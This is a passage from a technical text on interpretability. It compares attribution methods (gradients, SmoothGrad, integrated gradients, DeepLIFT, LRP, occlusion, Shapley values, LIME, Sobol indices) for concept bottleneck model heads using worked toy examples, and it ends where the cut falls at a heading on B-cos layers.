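Gradient × activation always uses a baseline of zero, whether or not zero means absence. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that made identical predictions on handwritten digits, one reading pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks had the same plain gradients, but their attributions differed under gradient × input and under integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Similarly, if a designer codes a present concept as 0 and an absent one as −1, gradient × activation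 gives wheels and windshield no credit on the input originally coded (1, 1), because both activations are now zero.

Bottleneck models already have a version of this problem. When the head of Koh and colleagues' bird model receives logits, an activation of zero means a probability of 50%, so contributions measured from zero compare the bird with one whose attributes are each as likely to be present as absent. With integrated gradients, the user can move the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that shifting or stretching the inputs leaves the attributions unchanged if the baseline and the model change to match. That guarantee doesn't cover converting probabilities to logits, because the conversion is nonlinear.

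### Averaging slopes over a neighborhood

A deep network's slopes can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look the same to people. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ_i ∇s(c + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad still gives a slope, but one averaged over a neighborhood whose size the user sets through σ. This partly addresses Plumb and colleagues' complaint that users cannot adjust the neighborhood of a Taylor expansion. For 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂, the slopes are linear in the activations, so the noise cancels on average and SmoothGrad gives (5, 3) at (1, 1) for any σ. For ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), it gives 0.5 for each concept at (0.5, 0.5), where the slopes jump from 0 to 1.

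The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because with many samples the average of the gradients is the gradient of a blurred copy of the score.

For concepts, a more serious problem is that noise can push activations outside their possible range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats samples beyond the range of the data as meaningless and reports that they contribute to almost every SmoothGrad map of an image, in proportions of up to 12.62%. Concept probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, so noise is more likely to push them out of range. At (1, 1), half of the noisy values for each concept exceed 1, so three quarters of the copies contain at least one impossible activation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook,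 keeps each noisy image within the valid range. If concept activations are clipped at 1 for the same purpose, noise at (1, 1) can only lower them. With σ = 0.2, the average activation falls to 0.92 and the slopes of 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ fall to about 4.76 and 2.76.

### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to get contributions that always add up. The user picks a baseline c⁰, and the method averages each slope along the straight line from there to the input:

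IG_j = (c_j − c⁰_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂c_j(c⁰ + α(c − c⁰)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both activations equal α, so the slopes of 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ are 2 + 3α and 3α. Their averages along the line are 3.5 and 1.5. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these add up to the full change in the score, which is 5. Unlike the slopes, the averages fit the two-level template, but they predict the effects of small changes poorly. Lowering the wheels activation from 1 to 0.9 reduces the score by 0.5, while a weight of 3.5 would imply a drop of 0.35.

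In practice, the integral is replaced with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points. Their formula takes the slope at the end of each step, so 20 steps give 3.575 and 1.575 for the car score, or 5.15 in total. Taking the slope at the middle of each step is exact here even with a single step, since the slopes at (0.5, 0.5) are 3.5 and 1.5. Extra points add little computation for a concept head, because the large network that computes the concepts runs once and only the small head reruns.

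The contributions depend on the choice of a straight-line path. If the path first raises the wheels from 0 to 1 and then the windshield, the wheels contribute 2 and the windshield 3. In the other order, the wheels contribute 5 and the windshield 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths allows other methods, such as Shapley values. The even split of the 3 therefore follows from a fairness rule rather than from anything in the head.

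The line also runs through inputs that may never occur. If the training data contain only cars with or without wheels, training has not constrained the head at (0.5, 0.5), yet the result depends on how the head behaves there. For example, 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂² agrees with the car score at every combination of 0 and 1, but integrated gradients gives it contributions of 3 and 2 instead of 3.5 and 1.5. The plain gradient has the same weakness, since the windshield's slope at (1, 1) is 6 instead of 3.

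The baseline matters just as much. Starting from average activations of (0.5, 0.5), where the car score is 1.75, the contributions are 2.125 and 1.125, which sum to 3.25. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero, such as a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against, which seems the better guide for concepts. A baseline of zeros is suitable for explaining why the model sees a car rather than an empty scene, while average activations are suitable for explaining why the score is higher than usual.

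### Saturation

The gradient can be zero for a concept that plainly matters. Let the score be

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as the activations grow and stays at 1 once their sum reaches 1, so either wheels or a windshield is enough. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient × activation. SmoothGrad doesn't help unless the noise is large enough to reach the region where the output still rises. With σ = 0.2 both gradient components are still practically zero, and with σ = 0.5 they are about 0.08.

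Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each concept 0.5, because both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half. Shrikumar and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues both treat the zero gradients as a failure and use examples like this one to motivate their methods. Srinivas and Fleuret object that these methods make the answer depend on the baseline, and would assign the whole score to the constant 1 in the formula.

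Zero is the correct weight for the wheels in the Taylor-linear sense, because making them slightly fainter does not change the output. It misleads only readers who take it as a contribution and conclude that the model ignored the wheels. Giving the credit to a constant is also exact, but it would tell a radiologist very little about which findings led to a high arthritis grade.

### Rules that pass credit back through the layers

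DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) computes contributions without an integral. It runs the head on the baseline and on the input, and records every unit's activation in both runs. In the backward pass, its basic "Rescale" rule replaces each nonlinear unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the ReLU version of the car score, the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. Each concept gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 through the unit, and the wheels get another 2 directly. The ratio is also ½ in the saturated example, where each concept again gets 0.5.

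Ancona and colleagues find that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially in simple models, but fails to when a network multiplies activations. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT assigns contributions of 1 and 1, although the function rises only from 0 to 1. In their formulation, DeepLIFT's rule changes the gradient only at nonlinear units, so if the car score is coded with an actual multiplication, DeepLIFT reduces to gradient × activation and the total is 8. Heads that multiply concept probabilities, like the one Lin and colleagues built for ultrasound scans, would have the same problem.

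Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The gradient and integrated gradients give the same attributions for both networks because they depend only on the function.

The Rescale rule can also hide one of two concepts that are both necessary. If the head computes min(c₁, c₂), as above, and c = (1, 0.6), Rescale and integrated gradients both assign 0.6 to the windshield and 0 to the wheels. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately and assigns 0.3 to each concept. Shrikumar and colleagues tested these methods on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, with a network that had to detect, among other things, whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using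 RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to what each input added. In the ReLU version of the car score, 2 of the 5 points go straight to the wheels and 3 go to the unit. The unit's total is 1 + 1 − 1, so its 3 points split into 3 for the wheels, 3 for the windshield and −3 for the bias. The wheels end up with 5 points and the windshield with 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that this basic form, ε-LRP, equals gradient × activation in a ReLU network, so it adds nothing new for a ReLU head. It does worse with sigmoid units, because the ratio of output to input becomes huge when the input is near zero, and they found the results meaningless.

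Other versions of LRP pass back only positive influences. For the car score, the "z⁺" version happens to return 3.5 and 1.5. In the car-and-plant model, the car score was 1.8 from wheels minus 0.2 from leaves. The z⁺ version assigns all 1.6 to the wheels, so the result doesn't show that leaves lowered the score.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a deeper fault in the z⁺ rule, which multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so it sends every starting vector toward a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change only the size or sign of the explanation, even though they decide the class.

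Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images with each of three image networks by explaining a random class instead of the true one. For the affected methods, the explanation barely changed, with a similarity close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT and the LRP rule equivalent to gradient × input passed, but DeepLIFT failed when it was stopped from mixing positive and negative credit. The effect was nearly complete even in the smallest network, which had six layers. A concept head often has two or three layers, so the effect should be smaller there, but they didn't test a network that short.

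LRP researchers had already proposed repairs. Contrastive LRP subtracts the explanation for the other classes, but Sixt and colleagues answer that the underlying collapse remains. Composite LRP uses the gradient-like rule in the final dense layers and the positive rules only in the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues object that the later layers can then rescale regions of the picture but can't bring out different details. This objection applies to relevance computed for pixels. If the concepts sit just below the dense layers, their relevance comes only from the gradient-like rule, so it equals gradient × activation and avoids the collapse.

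### Logit or probability

Even a linear head has two sets of slopes, one for the raw class scores, or logits, and another for the softmax probabilities. Take the car-and-plant model again, with weights of 2 and −1 for cars and −1.5 and 2.5 for plants. The slope of a class probability depends on all the scores:

∂p_y/∂c_j = p_y · Σ_k p_k · (∂s_y/∂c_j − ∂s_k/∂c_j)

With a car probability of 92%, the slope of that probability is 0.26 for wheels and −0.26 for leaves, so the two matter equally on the probability scale, although wheels matter twice as much on the logit scale. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, which builds image heatmaps from gradients, and points out that the subtraction removes regions that support another class.

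The strongest argument against logits comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Adding the same function to every logit can change the logit slopes arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. For example, adding 5 times the leaves activation to both scores changes the weight of leaves for "car" from −1 to 4, while every prediction stays the same. Training doesn't settle whether to use logits or probabilities either, because the usual loss takes logits but applies the softmax internally, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes.

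Probabilities saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂, starting from zero. With inputs of 50 and 0, x₁ contributes 0.5. With 100 and 100, each input contributes only 0.25, because the output can't rise any further. If the running score of 5 is the logit of a yes-or-no car detector, the probability is 99.3%, and its slopes are just 0.033 for the wheels and 0.020 for the windshield. Integrated gradients gives them 0.38 and 0.12, so the wheels' share rises from 70% to 76%. Most of the increase in probability happens early on the path, where the windshield has little effect.

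Shrikumar and colleagues use logits but subtract the average contribution across classes. Doing the same with slopes gives 1.75 for wheels and −1.75 for leaves. Anything added to all logits cancels out and nothing saturates, so the method meets both objections and seems the best default for a concept head. The difference between the logits of two named classes works equally well.

Gradients can also be taken of log-probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* tried this with two Grad-CAM variants and found few noticeable differences from plain probabilities. This is unsurprising for a gradient at a single input, since the gradient of log p_y is just the gradient of p_y multiplied by 1/p_y. For pixel attributions, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods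 did better with logits and Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

### Uses on concept activations

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies LRP to ordinary image networks and treats the channels of a hidden layer as concepts. People name the channels by looking at example images. In one picture of a dog, the "fur" channel has more relevance than the "eye" channel. Achtibat and colleagues choose the example images by relevance because a channel can be strongly active without contributing much to the prediction, a difference that Han and colleagues' word clouds can't show.

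Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to locate concepts in the image, not to measure their weight. Their head is linear, so they read the weights directly and compare classes by the differences between their weights. This comparison yields a small set of concepts that guarantees the prediction, and the gradient methods then trace those concepts back to the pixels.

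The time-series model STELLE, from November 2025, does apply integrated gradients to the head. Ferfoglia and colleagues explain the class probability rather than the logit, so the contributions they compute are subject to the saturation described above. Their baseline is zero, which represents an average match with a formula rather than no match, because the model standardizes its formula scores before this step.

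They also compute contributions for the activations before a squashing function, z/(1 + |z|), and argue that this avoids compressing large values. This argument fails at least when the logit is a weighted sum of the squashed activations, because integrated gradients of that logit then gives each concept its weight times its squashed activation, whether computed for the activations before or after squashing. Because of the final rescaling, the contributions no longer add up to the change in probability, and a formula that lowers the probability doesn't get a negative contribution.

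## What does removing concepts or fitting a simple model say?

Derivatives show how a head responds to small changes in its concepts. We can also make a large change, such as resetting a concept to its baseline, and run the head again to see how much the score changes. This works for any head, even one without useful derivatives, such as a decision tree.

### Removing or adding one concept

Occlusion starts from the actual activations, resets one concept to its baseline and records how far the score falls:

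occlusion_j = s(c) − s(c with c_j replaced by c⁰_j)

Insertion starts from the baseline and adds one concept:

insertion_j = s(c⁰ with c⁰_j replaced by c_j) − s(c⁰)

With k concepts, either method takes k + 1 runs of the head, one for the starting point and one for each concept.

The car score 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ is 5 when the wheels (c₁) and windshield (c₂) are both present, at (1, 1). With a baseline of zero, removing the wheels lowers the score to 0 and removing the windshield lowers it to 2, so occlusion gives (5, 3). Adding only the wheels to the baseline raises the score from 0 to 2, and adding only the windshield leaves it at 0, so insertion gives (2, 0). Occlusion counts twice the 3 points that need both concepts, and insertion leaves them out, so the attributions add up to 8 and 2 instead of 5.

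Occlusion agrees with the slopes here only because the score is linear in each concept when the other is fixed. For 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂², the windshield's slope at (1, 1) is 6, but occlusion still gives 3. In the saturated score 1 − ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂), either concept is enough for the full score, so occlusion gives both concepts 0, which wrongly suggests that the head does not use them. Insertion gives both 1.

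*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to concepts and shows that they give identical results when the head is linear apart from a constant. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses a form of occlusion on an ordinary image network. It links each concept to several network channels, masks those channels and measures the drop in the class score. The evaluation of this step relies on examples because no true contributions were available for comparison.

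### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles the double counting by adding the concepts one at a time and averaging over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the score when the concepts in the set S have their actual activations and all others are at baseline. The contribution of concept j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · (v(S with j) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before j.

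The two concepts in the car score can be added in two orders, which give (2, 3) if the wheels come first and (5, 0) if the windshield does. The averages are (3.5, 1.5), which sum to 5 and match the averages of the insertion and occlusion results. This match holds for any number of concepts k as long as they interact only in pairs, so 2k + 2 runs are enough for such a head.

Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients. For min(c₁, c₂) at (1, 0.6), integrated gradients gave all the credit to the windshield, but each concept gets a Shapley value of 0.3.

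Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only contributions that are complete, give nothing to a concept that is already absent, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that adding a concept to any combination of the others raises the score by at least as much as before, the concept's contribution doesn't fall. The proof takes the function v as given, so it doesn't establish what "absent" should mean.

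Computing exact values requires scoring every combination of the k concepts, which takes 2ᵏ runs. The table compares this with the other methods for three models discussed earlier. Its last row refers to Sobol indices, a variance-based measure explained below.

| Head runs | Knee model, 10 concepts | Han and colleagues' model, 30 concepts | Bird model, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or insertion, k + 1 | 11 | 31 | 113 |
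| Exact Shapley values, 2ᵏ | 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 5 × 10³³ |
| Sobol indices, n(k + 2) with n = 1,000 | 12,000 | 32,000 | 114,000 |

*Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This matters little for ten concepts, because the knee model's head has only about 3,000 weights. Running it 1,024 times takes around 3 million multiplications, far fewer than the image network needs for a single x-ray. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) also enumerates every combination of 10 or 11 players to get true values for testing an approximation. For a small head, enumeration stays practical up to about 20 concepts, or a million runs. The bird model doesn't need enumeration because its head is linear, so each Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the baseline.

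For larger sets, Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression. It switches sets of concepts on and off, runs the head on each combination, and fits a linear model to the scores. A combination with m of the k concepts present gets the weight

(k − 1) / [C(k, m) · m · (k − m)]

where C(k, m) is the number of such combinations. With ten concepts, a combination with one concept present or one missing has a weight of 0.1, and one with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the linear model to match the score at both. For the car score, φ₁ and φ₂ must therefore add up to 5, and the regression minimizes (2 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)², which gives 3.5 and 1.5 again. The user chooses how many combinations to run. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needs fewer than random orders do for similar accuracy.

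ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among concepts, not to explain single predictions. *LIBERTy* (2026), which tests ConceptSHAP, notes that it mainly describes behavior across a whole data set.

### LIME's answer depends on where it samples

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fits a simple model to the scores of altered inputs. It minimizes

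Σ_z π(z) · (s(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where g is a linear model, π(z) gives more weight to samples near the input, and Ω keeps the explanation short, for example by allowing only ten nonzero weights. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the input and σ is the width of the neighborhood. LIME needs one run per sample, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples when they timed it on a random forest. For text and images, they created the samples by removing words or graying out patches.

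Concept activations are numbers, so they can be switched off or changed slightly, and the choice affects the result. If the samples vary the two concepts independently and there is no Ω, a regression on the car score gives coefficients of 2 + 3m₂ and 3m₁, where m₁ and m₂ are the weighted average activations in the sample.

| Samples | Average activations | Wheels | Windshield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small symmetric noise around (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 |
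| Uniform between 0.8 and 1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Four on/off combinations, weight halved for each missing concept | (0.67, 0.67) | 4 | 2 |
| Four on/off combinations, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

All four rows describe the same head at the same input. With on/off samples, narrowing the neighborhood moves LIME's weights from the Shapley values toward the occlusion values. A published LIME weight therefore means little without the sampling scheme and the neighborhood width.

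The last row matches the Shapley values only because there are two concepts. If the score is 6c₁c₂c₃, an equally weighted regression on the eight on/off combinations gives each concept 1.5, or 4.5 in total, while the Shapley values are 2 each. Even with two concepts, the regression has an intercept of −0.75, so it predicts 4.25 at (1, 1) instead of 5. Lundberg and Lee made the general point that LIME's weights, chosen by rule of thumb, don't recover Shapley values.

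Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that an unweighted regression gives the same answer on average as SmoothGrad when the noise is normally distributed. SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples in their experiments, so there is little reason to use the regression if the head has gradients.

A linear function is an easy test for LIME because the right weights are known. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied the version for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into four bins and fits a linear model using only whether each feature of a sample falls into the same bin as the input. They proved that LIME's weight for each feature of a linear function is proportional to its slope, and that features the function doesn't use get a weight near zero. But the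 factor differs between features because it depends on the bin edges and the neighborhood width. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

That analysis simplified how LIME weights its samples. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed the default software and reached essentially the same conclusion. They also showed that the explanation depends on the input only through its bins, so it stays the same until a feature crosses a bin edge and can then change completely. Someone who wants the slopes of a concept head should turn the binning off.

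Sampling noise is another problem with on/off samples. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sample size that guarantees a given accuracy, and this size grows as d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ with the number of features d. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a head with ten concepts has only 1,024 on/off combinations, and running all of them eliminates the noise.

### Importance as a share of variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each concept when the concepts vary independently. The first-order index counts what a concept does alone, and the total index adds its interactions with others:

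S_j = Var(E[s | c_j]) / Var(s)

T_j = 1 − Var(E[s | all concepts except c_j]) / Var(s)

Suppose wheels and windshield are each present with probability one half. The car score then has a variance of 4.19, of which 73% comes from wheels alone, 13% from the windshield alone and 13% from their interaction. The total indices are 0.87 for wheels and 0.27 for the windshield. A standard estimate for k concepts uses n(k + 2) runs, where n is often in the thousands.

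These figures describe the head over a whole distribution of inputs, not at (1, 1). We can get indices for one input by adding small independent noise to it. At (1, 1), the shares are then close to 25/34 (74%) and 9/34 (26%), the squared slopes divided by their sum. Squaring removes the sign, so the shares don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. Sobol indices are better suited to detecting whether a head has interactions. If the first-order and total indices agree for every concept, the score is a sum of separate functions of the concepts, and occlusion, insertion and Shapley values are equal.

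The underlying split into separate effects and interactions is called the Hoeffding decomposition. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) argues that the usual linear head limits the performance of bottleneck models. It also objects to explanations that use about 50 concepts per class score on average. Computing exact Shapley values for a nonlinear head with that many concepts would be far from feasible.

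### What counts as absent

All of these methods except the local forms of LIME and Sobol need a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the common choices as zero, the average input, examples drawn from the training data, and a reference made for the type of data, such as a blurred image.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the car-and-plant model, the leaves had an activation of 0.2 and a weight of −1 for "car", so these faint leaves contribute −0.2 against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is the average photograph and its leaves activation is 0.5, they contribute +0.3, because this photograph has fewer leaves than usual. Both numbers are correct, since the leaves are compared with a different baseline in each case.

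For the car score, moving the baseline from zero to (0.5, 0.5) changes occlusion from (5, 3) to (2.5, 1.5), insertion from (2, 0) to (1.75, 0.75) and the Shapley values from (3.5, 1.5) to (2.125, 1.125). The three methods give closer results because the steps from baseline to input are smaller.

For heads that receive logits, zero is again a poor baseline. When Koh and colleagues marked a bird attribute as absent by hand, they set its logit to the 5th percentile of its training values, and they used the 95th percentile for "present". The 5th percentile is also a sensible baseline for attribution, because the head received such values in training and they do indicate absence.

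### Concepts that occur together

We can average the score over many values of the missing concepts instead of using one fixed baseline. The interventional version draws these values from the whole data set, regardless of the values of the other concepts. The conditional version draws them only from examples that match the concepts still present. The two versions agree when concepts are independent, which is rare.

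Suppose half of the training photographs show a car with wheels and a windshield, (1, 1), and the other half show neither, (0, 0). Three different heads give every one of these photographs the same score:

| Head | Interventional Shapley values at (1, 1) | Conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ | (1.75, 0.75) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| 2c₂ + 3c₁c₂ | (0.75, 1.75) | (1.25, 1.25) |
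| 5c₁ | (2.5, 0) | (1.25, 1.25) |

The conditional values are the same for all three heads, because seeing either concept reveals the other. The windshield gets credit even in the last head, which doesn't use it. The interventional values differ between the heads, but only because they depend on the heads' scores for wheels without a windshield and a windshield without wheels. These combinations never occur in the data, so training didn't determine those scores.

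Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally, then assumed independence to make them easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the simplified version is the correct definition. They say that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, so later attempts to "improve" the software by conditioning were a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches. Conditioning requires an additional model of how the features depend on each other, and intervening produces inputs unlike any in the training data.

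In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was practically guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log odds, and in such a model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change caused by setting it to its average. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model used some genes and ignored others correlated with them.

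Someone who wants to know how a head uses its concepts is in the same position as the loan applicant, so the interventional version is the better choice. The objection about impossible inputs is still serious for concepts, because a head can receive a beak without a bird, or a wing that is both entirely red and entirely black. Koh and colleagues gave all training birds of a species the same attribute labels, so a head trained on those labels gets at most 200 of the 5 × 10³³ combinations. A linear head has the same weights everywhere, so testing it on other combinations doesn't change them. A multilayer head trained on the same labels could do almost anything on the remaining combinations, and its Shapley values would mostly reflect its behavior there.

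A partial remedy is to switch related concepts together. Koh and colleagues do this when they correct the bird model by hand, replacing all the wing colors at once. Treating each group as a single player avoids many impossible birds and reduces the number of runs. However, the result gives one contribution for wing color without dividing it among the individual colors.

### Overwriting a concept by hand

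A radiologist who changes a bone-spur score from 1 to 0 is performing occlusion. More generally, an intervention on a bottleneck replaces c_j with a new value c′_j, and its effect is

s(c with c_j replaced by c′_j) − s(c)

This is a finite change, so the slope predicts it exactly only if the score is a straight line in that concept. The car score is a straight line in the windshield concept, and lowering the windshield from 1 to 0.4 reduces the score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The windshield's Shapley value of 1.5 would suggest a drop of only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Shapley values divide up a total fairly, but they are wrong for predicting the effect of a single correction. Occlusion gives the correct effect of removing one concept, but these effects can't simply be added to get the effect of removing several. Removing both concepts lowers the score by 5, although their separate effects add up to 8.

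Koh and colleagues corrected the knee model's concepts one after another, in a fixed order chosen on separate data. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A correction moves an activation to its true value, not to a baseline, so the drop in error doesn't measure the concepts' contributions. If the model already has the right value for a concept, correcting it changes nothing, even if the concept contributes a lot to the score.

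They also stress that an intervention changes only a number in the model. A model may predict arthritis from swelling even if swelling doesn't cause it. Lowering the swelling score then lowers the predicted grade, but treating the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis. The same limit applies to every contribution in this section.

### When the weights also read the input

Removing a concept has a clear meaning as long as the head receives only the concept activations. In a self-explaining network, the weights θ_j(x) come from the raw input, so "removing the windshield" could mean at least two things.

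Suppose a photograph shows both wheels and a windshield, and the network computes a weight of 5 for the wheels and 0 for the windshield. If we set the windshield's activation to zero and keep the weights, the score doesn't change. With fixed weights the score is linear, so occlusion, insertion and Shapley values all return the declared contributions, (5, 0), and can't serve as a check on them. If we erase the windshield from the photograph and run the network again, the weight of the wheels may fall to 2, which lowers the score by 3. The windshield's measured effect therefore depends on whether the weights are recomputed, which is the side-channel problem that Koh and colleagues described.

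Attention causes a milder version of the problem even when it is computed from the concepts alone. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a head in which a softmax distributes attention among concepts, and proves that a concept set to zero adds nothing to the output but still receives some of the attention. For example, suppose wheels and windshield each have an exponentiated attention score of 3, so each gets half of the attention. Setting the windshield to zero lowers its exponentiated score to 1, so the wheels get three quarters of the attention and their part of the output grows by half. Deleting the windshield from the list would instead give the wheels all of the attention and double their part of the output.

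Editing the input avoids the choice between fixed and updated weights, because the whole model runs again. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, do this for LIME and KernelSHAP, using a language model to rewrite sentences and an image generator to add or remove objects. According to automatic checkers, 96.8% of the edited examples had the requested concepts. The checkers tested only for the listed concepts, so they wouldn't detect unintended changes to the lighting or background. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, also alter images, but they fit their simple model to the concept activations instead of the class score. Their method therefore shows how image changes affect a concept's activation, but not how the head uses that concept.

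Edits also measure more than a concept's weight in the head. If erasing the windshield also lowers the encoder's activation for wheels, the drop in the score includes that effect too. Every sample also requires running the generator and the full network. Testing all 1,024 combinations takes almost no compute with the knee model's head alone, but with edits it would require 1,024 edited x-rays.

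## Can the weights that a model declares be taken at face value?

A model that declares its weights can be explained without the choices that post-hoc methods involve, such as a baseline, a path or a sampling scheme, because the network computes the weights θ_j(x) while computing the score. The products θ_j(x)h_j(x) add up to the score exactly. The explanation takes almost no extra computation and contains only numbers that the model used.

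These advantages prove less than they seem to, because a designer can give them to any model. Take a black box that computes a score s(x) by whatever means, and add a last step that turns the score into weights:

θ_j(x) = s(x) · h_j(x) / Σ_i h_i(x)²

The weighted sum of the activations is then s(x) again, as long as at least one activation is nonzero. The model can pass every prediction through these weights, so they are part of the forward pass. At (1, 1), where the car score is 5, both weights are 2.5. They would be the same in a model that ignores the windshield but also gives a score of 5 there.

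### The score does not determine the weights

Different weights can give the same score, as (5, 0) and (2, 3) did for the car. In general, θ and θ + v give the same score whenever v is orthogonal to the activations, meaning that Σ_j v_j h_j = 0. When the activations are (1, 1), the orthogonal vectors are the multiples of (1, −1), and adding one of them, (−3, 3), turns (5, 0) into (2, 3).

A linear head with constant weights avoids this problem because it applies the same weights to every input. The scores of k inputs with linearly independent activations give k equations, enough to solve for the k weights. When the weights can vary with the input, each further input adds one equation but k new unknowns, so more data never determine the weights.

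Attention in language models has the same weakness. An attention head computes a weight for each token and uses the weights to combine the tokens' vectors. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that the output doesn't determine the weights if there are more tokens than the rank of the matrix of vectors. With 200 tokens and a rank of 64, for example, the weights can change in 136 independent directions without changing the output. A concept model is the extreme case because each concept supplies a single number, so the rank is 1.

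*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that an alternative set of weights counts only if the attention head could have produced it. Attention weights can't be negative and must add up to one, which excludes many alternatives. The weights of a self-explaining network usually have no such limits, so the network could produce almost any alternative.

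Designers can add limits of their own, such as the penalty on weight drift, though in the car example that penalty was lower for the even split, whose weights are not slopes. *LiD-GLM* (2026) uses a model with the score β₀ + x·β + ν(x)·β, where β is fixed and ν is a nonlinear function. Without limits, ν can absorb or cancel the linear effects in β. *LiD-GLM* makes this less likely by limiting how fast ν can change and by starting training from an ordinary linear model. After training, a projection finds whatever part of ν is linear in the data and moves it into β.

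For the car score, with all four on/off combinations equally common, such a projection is the same regression that gave LIME's weights of 3.5 and 1.5. The projection makes the fixed weights unique, but like LIME's, they depend on the distribution of inputs. The remainder, 3(c₁ − ½)(c₂ − ½), still belongs to both concepts, and the projection does not determine how to divide it between them.

### B-cos layers choose one set of weights by design

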